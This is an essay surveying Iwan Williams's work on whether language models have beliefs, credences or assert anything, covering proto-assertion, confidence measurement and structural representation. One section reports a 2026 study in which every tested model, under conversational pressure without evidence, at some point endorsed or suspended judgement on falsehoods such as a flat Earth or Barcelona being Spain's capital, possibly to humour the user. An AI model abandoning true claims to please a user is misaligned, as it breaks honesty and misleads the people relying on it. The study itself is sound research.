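# Iwan Williams on whether large language models have beliefs or credences

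## The question, and what Williams has written that bears on it

Iwan Williams is a philosopher of mind and artificial intelligence and a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Philosophy of AI. His doctoral thesis at Monash University was about what humans and other animals need in order to have concepts. In *Concepts and Representational Format*, Williams (2021) argued that they do not need anything like an inner language, because concepts can also occur in mental maps or diagrams. More recently, he has studied how closely the inner workings of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, resemble human and animal thinking.

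Part of the question is whether a large language model believes anything. If you ask ChatGPT in many different ways what the capital of France is, its answers will broadly agree that it is Paris. Does the model believe that Paris is the capital of France? Is it more confident of that than of what the capital of Chad is? Williams has devoted no paper to either question. Readers have to piece his view together from papers on assertion, representation and intention, and from an early 2026 interview, the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*.

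### Belief, credence and intention

A belief is a mental state that takes something to be true. Someone who believes that the shops close at six is wrong if they close at five. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, which philosophers often write as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Someone with a credence of 0.6 that it will rain thinks rain is more likely than not, but doesn't quite believe that it will rain. An intention, unlike a belief or a credence, commits someone to a course of action and guides them in carrying it out.

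On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Williams used a fridge to explain the difference between beliefs and intentions. If someone believes there is beer in the fridge and it turns out to be empty, they should drop the belief, because beliefs are supposed to fit the facts. If they intend to put beer in the fridge, its being empty is no reason to drop the intention. The contents of the fridge should change to match the intention instead. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Williams also describes it as a difference in function. Beliefs have a descriptive function, to match how the world is, and intentions have a directive function, to bring something about. This distinction is hard to apply to an LLM, because an internal state related to Paris might record a fact about France or might only push the model towards producing the word "Paris".

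One can also describe any mental state by how it feels or by its functional role, meaning what typically causes it and what it typically causes. Pain seems to be mostly a matter of how it feels. The podcast's host, Sam Bennett, gave the example of intending to drink coffee. The intention may involve a felt urge towards the mug, but it also makes reaching for the mug more likely and holds back competing actions. Williams suggested that belief may be more a matter of role than of feeling.

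If a belief is whatever plays a certain role, researchers can look for something that plays that role in a neural network without first finding out whether the network is conscious. People who think that only a conscious subject can believe anything will reject this approach, and Williams does not try hard to persuade them. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) set aside John Searle's Chinese Room argument that computation alone cannot produce understanding and that genuine understanding requires consciousness. They assume that readers who take machine assertion seriously at all already accept one of the many replies to Searle.

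### How a language model produces text

An LLM is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through its layers, and then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens before it: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

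Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that chatbots are trained in two stages. In pre-training, the network processes a body of text, often trillions of words long, while an algorithm adjusts its weights to improve its predictions of the next token. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Engineers then fine-tune it, first on examples of good responses and then on people's rankings of different answers, to make helpful, honest and harmless answers more likely. The finished model writes by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text, and repeating the process on the longer text.

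Williams thinks it worth stressing that nobody writes the rules by which the model arrives at an answer, because many people don't know this. Engineers can specify every matrix multiplication in the network and still not know, in terms a person could follow, how it solved a given problem. So nobody can find out whether the model has beliefs just by studying that specification.

The probabilities can also mislead anyone interested in credence, because they attach to pieces of text rather than to propositions. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 after the words "The capital of France is". This shouldn't be read as a credence of 0.6 that Paris is the capital, since part of the other 0.4 may go to continuations that agree with it, such as "the city of Paris". Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that the gap between these probabilities and credences is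 intractable.

### Literal belief, or a manner of speaking

Williams observes that AI researchers are comfortable saying that a model knows something, and that they occasionally speak of its beliefs. Philosophers disagree about how literally to take such statements.

Some people at the realist end of the debate hold that models literally have mental states. Millière and Buckner summarise a particularly strong version of this view from Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. They argue that people are good at recognising when someone has answered a question, and that the same everyday practice leads people to say, and mean literally, that an LLM has answered one. This gives some justification for thinking that it has. But answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies saying that the LLM answered also justifies saying that it has them, and nobody needs to look inside the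 network. The argument is vulnerable because it relies on the everyday practice being as trustworthy with LLMs as it is with people. A sceptic will reply that pre-training produces systems whose text resembles human text whether or not there is a mind behind it, and that the practice might fail in exactly this situation.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, set a harder test. They ask whether models have internal representations, meaning states that stand for something, correctly or incorrectly. They also ask whether models have the dispositions to act that would go with beliefs and desires. According to Millière and Buckner, Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for representations strong but the step to full beliefs debatable, partly because a model's answers can shift with the wording of the prompt.

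Deflationary views treat talk of machine belief as loose, or as referring to something less than belief. Some philosophers regard it as an error, others as a useful fiction. Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, defended a deflationary view just after ChatGPT appeared. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) distinguishes the bare model, the network with its trained weights, from the chatbot or other system built around it. Fundamentally, the bare model only predicts sequences. After "The first person to walk on the Moon was" it produces "Neil Armstrong". After "Twinkle twinkle" it produces "little star", and after a phrase about where Frodo Baggins returned once the ring was destroyed, it produces "the Shire". A human reader sees a fact about the world, a line from a nursery rhyme and a fact about a novel, but the model does the same thing each time, and nothing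 in the task distinguishes the case where truth matters.

One could still say that the model "knows" which words tend to follow which. But Shanahan thinks it is a category mistake to confuse knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A bare model can contain knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, which doesn't require it to believe anything.

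It at least makes sense to ask whether the whole chatbot has beliefs. For a simple question-answering system, Shanahan's answer is still no, because having any beliefs about the world requires being able to revise them in light of evidence from it. Talk of belief would be less of a problem for a system that formed hypotheses about a picture, checked them (perhaps by asking a person), and then adjusted its language model so as not to repeat the false ones. Shanahan expressly does not claim that no LLM-based system could ever be properly described as having beliefs. Shanahan also doesn't object to casual speech, such as saying that a phone thinks we are in the car park, because everyone understands that it is shorthand.

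The part about chatbots has dated. By 2024 Williams and Bayne could point out that most leading systems handled audio and video as well as text, and many now work with external tools and databases. The simple text-only chatbot is no longer the typical case. That does not show that the newer systems have beliefs by Shanahan's standard, since taking in more kinds of input is not yet the same as correcting oneself by it, but it does mean that the "no" for simple chatbots cannot just be carried over.

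Millière and Buckner object to the part about the bare model. They say it is a mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy, to infer from "training rewarded this network for predicting tokens" that "predicting tokens is all it does". The objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system ended up doing. Natural selection, for example, favours whatever leaves more offspring, and it has produced animals that can see and remember. They add that fine-tuning optimises models for things other than prediction. Shanahan had already considered both points. He replies that a fine-tuned model is still a model of which words follow which, only skewed towards words that human raters approve of. He also argues that even if richer mechanisms emerge in training, the bare model's mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth. This last claim seems to me the most vulnerable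 in the argument, or at least the most open to testing, since researchers can look inside a model and see how it handles true and false sentences.

Similar scepticism is still current. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating such systems as human, finds no strong evidence that they genuinely have intentionality, the property of being about something. It also holds that even if a model's words refer to things in the world, that would not justify crediting the model with a mind.

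### The works

PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, listed nine works by Williams in June 2026, none of them devoted to belief or credence. One is about the nature of musical beats and another is about grief therapy with chatbots that imitate the dead, but several of the others bear on the question.

The earliest is a 2023 comment in *Nature Human Behaviour*, written with Tim Bayne, who had been Williams's principal doctoral supervisor. Its main claim is its title, "The Turing test is not a good benchmark for thought in LLMs". A machine passes that test if a person exchanging messages with it cannot tell it from a human. The point has become more pressing because, as Millière and Buckner note, leading models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of the test.

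In a 2024 paper in *Inquiry*, Williams and Bayne discuss whether chatbots can assert things, and conclude by giving them an in-between status, "proto-assertion". They address belief in answering the objection that chatbots can't assert anything because, on many accounts, asserting something requires at least the capacity to believe or disbelieve it. In a few paragraphs, they say it is doubtful that chatbots have full beliefs, but likely that the underlying models have states that are "at least somewhat belief-like". Those paragraphs are Williams's most direct treatment of whether language models have beliefs, though they serve an argument about assertion.

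A belief that Paris is in France has to be about Paris, and it is not obvious how a network trained only on text could have internal states about anything other than text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that it could, if the model exploits a correspondence between relations among its internal states and relations among things in the world. He leaves open the empirical question of whether any model does this. If the argument works, it removes only one obstacle to machine belief, because a state can represent Paris without being a belief about it. The paper came out as a preprint in June 2025 and in *Mind & Language* in 2026.

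In "Intention-like representations in language models?", a preprint that was still under review at the time of the interview, Williams checks two kinds of internal state against five features that philosophers associate with intentions, with mixed results. He told the AITEC Philosophy Podcast that he chose intentions partly because beliefs and credences already got more discussion, which may also be why he has not written a paper on them. "Artificial Artists and their Intentions", written with five co-authors, is more positive. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, there is evidence that all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art may arise in at least some generative models.

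In the interview, Bennett asked why anyone would think that an LLM has something like a belief or a credence. Williams first cautioned that many people would not accept this view. He did think there was "some reason to take it somewhat seriously", and mentioned the consistency of models' answers and, as slightly more compelling evidence, experiments on their internal states. But he described the conclusion that these states act like beliefs as one that "some have drawn", and added that there had been some debate over whether the evidence was enough.

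Williams says even less about credence. Bennett introduced the word in the conversation and Williams repeated it, but the evidence he then described was about models treating statements as true or false. He did not say whether a model could be, for example, 60 per cent sure that a statement is true.

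## What a model's answers can show

Williams uses the example of Paris to make a modest argument from behaviour. ChatGPT answers much like someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France. But most people who write about France believe this, so a model trained on their writing could answer the same way just because it had learned how believers answer.

On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Williams didn't explain why he finds evidence from inside the model slightly more compelling, but his framing of the question suggests a reason. He wanted to know whether models produce humanlike text in something like the way people do, through states such as beliefs and desires. Answers alone can't settle that, because very different mechanisms could produce the same answers. If researchers find an internal state that goes with treating a sentence as true, and can change the model's answers by altering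 that state, they have learned something about the mechanism.

Later results also give some support to Williams and Bayne's 2023 comment against using the Turing test as a benchmark for thought. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had people chat with a human and a machine at the same time and then pick out the human. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, people picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time and LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 per cent of the time. Both models had been prompted to adopt a certain persona, and they did much worse without that prompt. It would be odd to conclude that the prompt gave GPT-4.5 the ability to think. Failing the test wouldn't show that a model couldn't think either, since it might think in a way that didn't look human.

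### Do chatbots assert anything?

In their 2024 paper, Williams and Bayne consider assertion, which is stating or claiming something, as a doctor does when telling a patient "it's cancer". Their "Thesis of Chatbot Assertion" is that chatbots are the kind of thing that can assert, and that some of what current chatbots write already counts as assertion.

They start with the case in favour. Chatbots seem to have the function of informing people. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a model that has only been pre-trained may only have the function of producing probable text, but that the right fine-tuning can give it the function of producing true or informative sentences. Chatbots also seem to present some outputs as fact and others not. People assume this distinction when they complain of "hallucination" if a chatbot presents a falsehood as fact, but not if it makes things up in a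 story they asked for.

Chatbots also behave much as people do after asserting something. They defend the claim if someone challenges it, give reasons for it, and withdraw it if it turns out to lack support. Williams and Bayne think this behaviour makes the case that chatbots are speakers much stronger than the case for a talking clock, which does none of these things. They deny making a "naïve inference" from the behaviour to the conclusion that chatbots are speakers.

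Of the objections they consider, the one about attitudes bears most directly on belief. Someone testing a microphone might say "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad", and understand every word, without asserting it. On many accounts, this is because the speaker lacks the right mental state. Assertion can't require believing what one says, because liars assert things they don't believe, so the objection requires only that a speaker be capable of belief or disbelief. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that our concept of assertion depends on the idea of deciding whether to say what one believes. Intentions may matter too. If some ants happened to trace the sentence about Chad in the sand, they wouldn't be asserting it, partly because they wouldn't intend to say anything.

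Other critics hold that chatbots don't understand their own words, or can't keep track of what their listeners think. Butlin and Viebahn have a different worry. They think a speaker must be open to sanction for breaking the rules of assertion, which requires that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to criticism, but losing credibility isn't bad for it, and they see little reason to think it is bad for today's chatbots.

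Williams and Bayne think both sides have serious arguments, so they want a view that explains why chatbots seem to make assertions, even if they don't fully do so. One candidate treats chatbots as proxies. Nickel, who proposed the idea in 2013, compares machine speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. When she asks for it, she is conveying her father's request. But when ChatGPT answers a question, usually nobody is in the father's position, because no person chose or approved the answer. The idea works better for a police department that lets an AI system issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for whatever it writes.

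Williams and Bayne take from Butlin and Viebahn a problem for the view that a chatbot speaks as a proxy for other people. If the proxy only passes on their words, like a person reading from a script, the view leaves out everything that makes a chatbot more than a talking clock. If the proxy has some freedom in how it speaks for them, it is making its own assertions about what they think, which requires the mental states that were in doubt.

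Fintan Mallory suggests instead that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe. A cardboard box can be a fire engine in a children's game without being able to put out fires, and a chatbot can be a speaker in the same way. Williams and Bayne object that this leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop. I think this objection is less decisive than their case against proxies. A fictionalist like Mallory could agree that chatbots come closer than calculators to using language as people do, and still deny that they come close enough to make literal assertions.

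Williams and Bayne base their own proposal on how children learn to speak. Suppose you ask a toddler what she did today and she says "zoo!". She seems to be doing something like what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo, but it isn't clear how well she understands the word, whether she has the right attitudes, or how far she can track what you already know. Williams and Bayne think assertion comes in degrees, as walking does. A child who can manage a few hesitant steps is neither fully a walker nor simply a non-walker. They call the equivalent stage in speech "proto-assertion". A proto-asserter has only some of the features of assertion, or has them only to a limited degree. Some philosophers disagree, saying that there must be a fact about whether the toddler has asserted something, because assertion doesn't come in degrees.

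Williams and Bayne put chatbots in this category too, though with different strengths from toddlers. Chatbots follow the rules of assertion much better, for example, but Williams and Bayne find it plausible that toddlers are closer to full assertion overall. They argue that the category is still narrow enough to exclude the self-calibrating thermometer, because it can't defend its readings, switch between stating and storytelling, or do most of the other things that count towards assertion.

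Williams and Bayne answer the objection about attitudes in the same way. Belief may not be all-or-nothing either, as the hard cases of animals, young children and people with delusions suggest, and chatbots "may turn out to be proto-believers". However, using proto-assertion as evidence for this would be circular, because Williams and Bayne use belief-like states as indirect support for the claim that chatbots are proto-asserters. A proto-asserter might also lack beliefs altogether, since it needs only some of the features of assertion. When Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots have something like beliefs, they rely mainly on experiments on models' internal states rather than on how chatbots talk.

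### Reading off a degree of confidence

Behaviour is even harder to interpret when the question is how confident a model is. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about attributing confidence to models. The first is that researchers who describe a model as 75 per cent confident generally mean it literally. Researchers often say they want honest models, and a model could give accurate probabilities by imitating a careful person, without reporting any confidence of its own. Researchers who worry about that must think there is some real confidence to report.

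Keeling and Street's second claim is that models plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. Researchers can partly predict from a model's internal states whether a sentence is true. But they point out that this would also be possible if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth. Even a belief-like state might only represent a sentence as true or false, without any degree of confidence. Their third claim is that even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may not work.

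To measure a model's confidence in an answer, researchers commonly ask it for a number, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or look at the probabilities it gives to possible next words. These methods can easily give different results. For example, a model asked whether N'Djamena is the capital of Chad might give "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "Correct" 0.10, "No" 0.20 and "Probably" 0.10, but write "95%" when asked how confident it is. These figures are invented, but the rest of the table follows from them.

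| Method | Apparent confidence |
|---|---|
| Ask the model for a number | 95% |
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 60% |
| Add the probability of "Correct", which means the same | 70% |
| Ignore "Probably" and compare only yes-answers with no-answers | 0.70 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 78% |
| Ask many times at temperature 0.5 and count the yes-answers | 0.37 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 88% |

Temperature is a setting that makes a model's choice of words more or less predictable. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales them all to add up to 1, which favours the most likely word. At a temperature of 1, about 70 per cent of the answers would be "Yes" or "Correct". So the user can change the model's apparent confidence without changing anything the model has learned.

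Keeling and Street accept that researchers could avoid this distortion by using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from all the possible words. But they think researchers would still need a reason to expect the spread of answers to reflect a credence. If researchers look at the probabilities directly, they have to decide how to treat answers such as "probably". That word also expresses an attitude to the claim, so ignoring it seems arbitrary, but there is no obvious way to combine a 70 per cent chance of "Yes" with a 12 per cent chance of "probably" into one number. The probabilities can also shift if the user rephrases the question as "Is it true that…?"

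Williams's Paris example resembles an informal version of the counting method, except that he imagines varying the question instead of repeating it. Varying the question helps with the problem of wording, but it doesn't explain why agreement among the answers should be a sign of belief rather than of how often people write that Paris is the capital of France.

### If behaviour were enough

This gap between answers and belief would matter less if believing something were largely a matter of behaving in the right way. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* that beliefs are like personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act and react as extraverts do, whatever kind of brain produces those tendencies. Likewise, what someone believes depends on how they tend to act, feel and reason, and their inner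 architecture matters only because it supports those tendencies.

Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience toward belief, so a chatbot without any could be at best an in-between case. But people will want a way to talk about what chatbots and robots are likely to do, so he introduces "belief*", which is belief without any commitment to consciousness. A model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on this when it is relevant to something else, rarely contradicts it, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and sticks to it unless given new evidence against it.

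Schwitzgebel thinks models probably meet this standard for Paris, but they didn't meet it in general when he tested them in early 2025. When asked which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron, then gave iron's atomic number as 27, then as 26, and finally settled on cobalt.

Williams and Schwitzgebel both allow for cases in between having and lacking a belief, but they disagree about what would settle whether a model has beliefs. For Schwitzgebel, looking inside a model could at most help to predict its behaviour or show whether it was conscious. Williams treats a model's internal workings as evidence in their own right, so on his approach two models that gave all the same answers might still differ in how belief-like their states were.

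### Consistency and pressure

Two studies from 2026 test models on the kinds of behaviour that Schwitzgebel lists. Williams does not discuss them in his paper with Bayne or in the podcast interview, because the studies came out later.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) examined whether a model's answers to different questions are consistent with one another. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which a player might secretly be the werewolf, and social science experiments with unknown results. For each case, they asked separately for three probability judgements and 13 decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet. Many of the decisions were equivalent for someone who only wanted the best average result. For example, a bet that wins two points if the patient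 is ill and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the chance of illness is above a third. Screening is worthwhile above the same threshold if missing a case is twice as bad as a needless test.

They then tried to explain all 16 outputs with a single hidden number between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. They estimated this number from a model's probability judgements and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the outputs. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, which were also more affected by how a question was presented and often acted only at a higher probability if the choice was described as a bet.

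This partly answers the worry about asking models for a number. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the other outputs, so the number is connected to what the model goes on to choose. But Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Keeling and Street distinguish two senses of "credence". Economists often use the word for a number that summarises someone's choices, whereas the researchers whom Keeling and Street discuss mean a mental state that helps to cause those choices. Smolin and Wilder have good evidence for credences in the economists' sense, but much less for credences as mental states.

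They also found that what a model has just written affects its answers. They had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case. It may therefore be better to attribute some beliefs to a model in a particular conversation than to the model in general.

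Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, studied how models respond when a conversation pushes them to give up a claim. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 5. The models rejected these at first. The researchers then pressed them without offering any evidence about the topic. They appealed to friendship and trust, told the models that they were only repeating their training data, and used the models' earlier concessions against them.

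Every model at some point endorsed a falsehood or suspended judgement about one. The older ones usually did so within three to eight turns. Some, including a Gemini model, accepted that Barcelona was the capital of Spain after the user argued that friends should trust each other. The newer models held out longer and resisted emotional appeals better, but still gave way to sceptical arguments about whether they could know anything.

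The Barcelona case closely resembles Williams's example. A model might name the right capital however one phrases the question, yet abandon that answer in a conversation that contains no new facts about Spain. Such an answer doesn't meet Schwitzgebel's requirement that a belief* be stable unless there is new evidence against it. But it is unclear how badly the models failed. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times, counted a model as giving way if it did so even once, and don't report how often it did. They also didn't try the same script on people, some of whom might say that the Earth is flat to end the conversation. The models may likewise have been humouring the user, although the prompts discouraged pretence and the researchers excluded answers that were openly hypothetical.

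The two studies' results are compatible, because Smolin and Wilder did not try to talk the models out of their answers. Their models did respond to evidence in one sense, since the estimates varied with the details of each case. But neither study compares how a model reacts to good evidence against something it has said with how it reacts to mere pressure. That comparison would better test whether a model can revise its beliefs in light of evidence, as Shanahan thinks a believer must be able to do.

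## Whether a model's internal states are about the world

Suppose a language model contains an internal state that makes it answer "Warsaw" whenever someone asks for the capital of Poland. That state might be about Poland, or it might only be about the words "Poland" and "Warsaw" and how often people write them together. In the second case, it could at best be accurate about what people write, and it couldn't be a belief about Poland even if it reliably led to the right answer.

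In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the internal states of LLMs can be about things outside language. But they warn that having such states doesn't entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a well-known argument that a system with access only to text can't connect words with the things they refer to. As Williams retells it, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A super-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and it gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and answers one of the islanders with the sort of message the other would have sent. Its replies seem sensible,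 but when the islander mentions coconuts, the octopus can't connect the signal with coconuts, which it has never come across. Bender and Koller think that text-only LLMs are in the same position.

Bender and Koller ask whether LLMs understand language, but Williams thinks the same worry arises about the models' internal states. He sets aside models that process images or control robots, because the octopus argument is hardest to answer for a model limited to text.

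Such a model may still have indirect contact with the world. People write about coconuts partly because of their dealings with coconuts, and the model learns from what they write. Millière and Buckner think this arguably gives the model's states an informational link to the world. Williams is more doubtful because people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. That seems less of a problem for lasting facts, since writing about Poland can reflect that Warsaw is its capital even when the writer is somewhere else.

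Other philosophers argue that a chatbot's words could refer to things in the world. On one theory of names, "Warsaw" refers to Warsaw because each speaker got the name from earlier speakers, in a chain going back to the city's naming. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that an LLM's words could refer by belonging to such chains. But a chatbot's answer could then be about Warsaw even if nothing inside the model was, so the argument does little to show that the model has beliefs.

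Williams looks instead at whether the model's internal states could be about the world because of how they are arranged.

### Correspondences are cheap

A structural correspondence pairs a model's internal states with other things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Whenever a certain relation R holds between states a and b, some relation S holds between the things paired with a and b. The two relations can be very different. On a timeline, for example, "further to the right" stands for "later".

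In a neural network, the relations are usually geometric. At any moment, the activity of a layer with n units is a list of n numbers, which researchers treat as a point in an n-dimensional space. Some points are closer together than others, and some lie in order along a line.

Williams discusses several experiments that found correspondences like this, all on models that are now old. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues gave colour words to three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) and compared the resulting points with a standard scheme that assigns each colour three coordinates. Words for similar colours tended to produce nearby points. The match was modest but statistically significant.

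Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something similar for space and time in Llama 2 and Pythia models. They used a probe, a simple, separate program trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. It could predict roughly where a landmark was or when an event happened. The activity for different events was also arranged in chronological order along certain dimensions.

Williams thinks it is too quick to conclude that these models represent colours, places and dates, because structural correspondences are very common. For example, three mugs of different heights correspond to three cities of different sizes if you pair the tallest mug with the largest city and so on down, but the mugs don't represent the cities.

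Williams argues that a correspondence makes something a representation only if the system exploits it and this explains why the system succeeds at some task. In the standard example, certain cells in a rat's brain are each most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places have strong connections. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If so, the rat finds its way because the pattern of connections matches the layout of its surroundings. The match between the mugs and the cities doesn't meet this condition, because nobody's success at anything depends on it.

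Williams assumes that some version of this theory of representation is right and asks what would follow for LLMs. He doesn't defend the theory in general, so his conclusions won't persuade someone who rejects theories of this kind.

Even if a correspondence isn't a coincidence, it may be a by-product of something else. The way people use words like "turquoise" and "navy" partly reflects how the colours look, so a model that mirrored only the use of the words would also mirror the colours, without relying on its resemblance to them. The octopus example illustrates the same possibility, which is the one Williams has most trouble ruling out.

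### Does the model use the structure?

Williams draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea to split the question of exploitation into two tests, which he calls causal sensitivity and success relevance.

A system is causally sensitive to a structure if the relations that make up the structure affect what the system does next. Shea imagines someone whose neurons differ slightly in colour, in shades that happen to match some pattern in the person's surroundings. The shades don't represent the pattern, in part because nothing in the brain responds to the neurons' colour.

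The best evidence Williams gives for causal sensitivity comes from a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They gave models a prompt that stated the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the network added a vector (a list of numbers) to its current state, which changed the answer it was on course to give from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other prompts, its answer tended to change in the same way, from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu".

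Williams suggests, as speculation, that the model might work out what to add by comparing France with Paris. With invented coordinates, suppose that France is at (2, 1), Paris at (2, 4) and Poland at (5, 1). Then:

Paris − France = (2, 4) − (2, 1) = (0, 3)

Poland + (0, 3) = (5, 4)

If the point (5, 4) leads the model to say "Warsaw", the model has found the answer by using a relation between two of its states. Such relations would then pass the test that the shades of neurons fail.

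Adding the vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and often it moved the right city up the model's ranking of possible next words without making it the answer. Williams treats the study as a hint of what good evidence would look like. He also points out that a model might be sensitive to one kind of relation and not another, so researchers would have to test the colour and time correspondences separately.

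Success relevance is harder to show. By chance, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in a faraway galaxy. The brain might even be sensitive to the distances between its own patterns. But the asteroids would still have nothing to do with how the frog catches flies, so its brain wouldn't represent them. One might think Poland is just as irrelevant to an LLM's success, because the model only takes in and puts out text. Williams replies that this depends on what counts as success.

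### If Poland moved its capital

Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news hardly spreads at first, and most people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model trained before the change still outputs "Warsaw". It now fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds as well as before if its task is to predict what people are likely to write. Nothing inside the model has changed, so we can't determine which task it has by looking inside it.

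One popular way to work out what an animal's internal states are about is to look at history. Frogs snap at small black flying things, and they have kept this habit because such things have usually been food. So a frog that catches one that isn't food has failed. Following Shea, Williams applies the same idea to LLMs and asks what their training reinforced.

Pre-training shapes a model to produce likely text. The usual measure of error is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the next word in the training text is "Warsaw" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the error is about 0.1. If the model gave it only 0.05, because it gave most of the probability to "Kraków", the error is about 3. The calculation doesn't depend on which city is actually Poland's capital. True sentences are often likely, but on Williams's view their likelihood is what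 shapes the model.

Fine-tuning on human ratings differs from pre-training because the raters may prefer an answer for being honest or correct. Like Butlin and Viebahn, Williams concludes that a model trained this way can have the task of giving true answers. After the move to Kraków, the answer "Warsaw" would therefore be a success for a model that has only been pre-trained but could be a failure for a fine-tuned one. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think fine-tuning on people's preferences can connect a model's states to the world, and they add that pre-training alone can do so in some limited domains.

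One difficulty with this is that raters reward what they believe to be true, so raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would have gone on rewarding "Warsaw". Williams could reply that raters are right often enough for the truth to explain much of what they reward, just as food explains the frog's habit even though some small black things aren't food. That is plausible for capitals, but less so for subjects on which raters share a mistake or can't tell a true answer from a convincing one.

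We can't tell what a model's internal states represent just from knowing its task. A model that only predicts text might still use facts about the world. Suppose it has to continue a story in which a character who is bad at geography names a country's capital. Williams suggests that the model could start from the real capital and move away from it to find a likely mistake. A fine-tuned model might give true answers by relying on word patterns alone, although Williams thinks there is more reason to expect such a model to develop states that track the facts.

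### Telling the world from the words

Williams proposes an experiment to find out which structure a model relies on. Researchers would alter the geometry of one of the model's layers to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and measure how much the model's performance improved. They would then do the same for the pairs of words that most often occur together. The change that helped more would indicate which structure the model exploits. Likewise, worsening the match to that structure should harm performance more than worsening the match to the other.

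The experiment only works if the two structures differ, and Williams thinks they often do. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers would also have to score a model that has only been through pre-training by how much probability it gives to likely text, and a fine-tuned model by how many true answers it gives.

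A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues comes closest to this among those Williams discusses. They trained probes to predict a city's latitude and longitude from the internal activity of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. When a prompt mentioned Tokyo, for example, they could then push the model's activity towards or away from the pattern that fitted Tokyo's real coordinates. Pushing it away made the models much worse at identifying a city's country, while pushing it closer helped only a little, perhaps because the models were already doing about as well as they could.

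Williams has two reservations. The first is that neither model had been fine-tuned on human ratings, so on his view the researchers should have scored their answers on how likely they were, not on whether they were true. This may not matter much in practice, since the most likely word after "Tokyo is located in the country of" is presumably also the true one. The second, more serious reservation is that Chen and colleagues altered only how well the models' internal states matched real geography, and didn't compare this with how well they matched word patterns. If people tend to mention nearby cities in similar contexts, pushing a state away from Tokyo's coordinates may also push it away from Tokyo's place in those patterns, and either change could have caused the damage.

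Williams's own experiment would help with this but might not settle it, because how often two words occur together is only a crude summary of how people use them. "Sydney" may occur with "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, but people mostly write "Canberra" after the words "the capital of Australia is". A model that had learned this finer pattern would look very much like one that represented the country's actual capital, and researchers can only rule out the word patterns they think to test.

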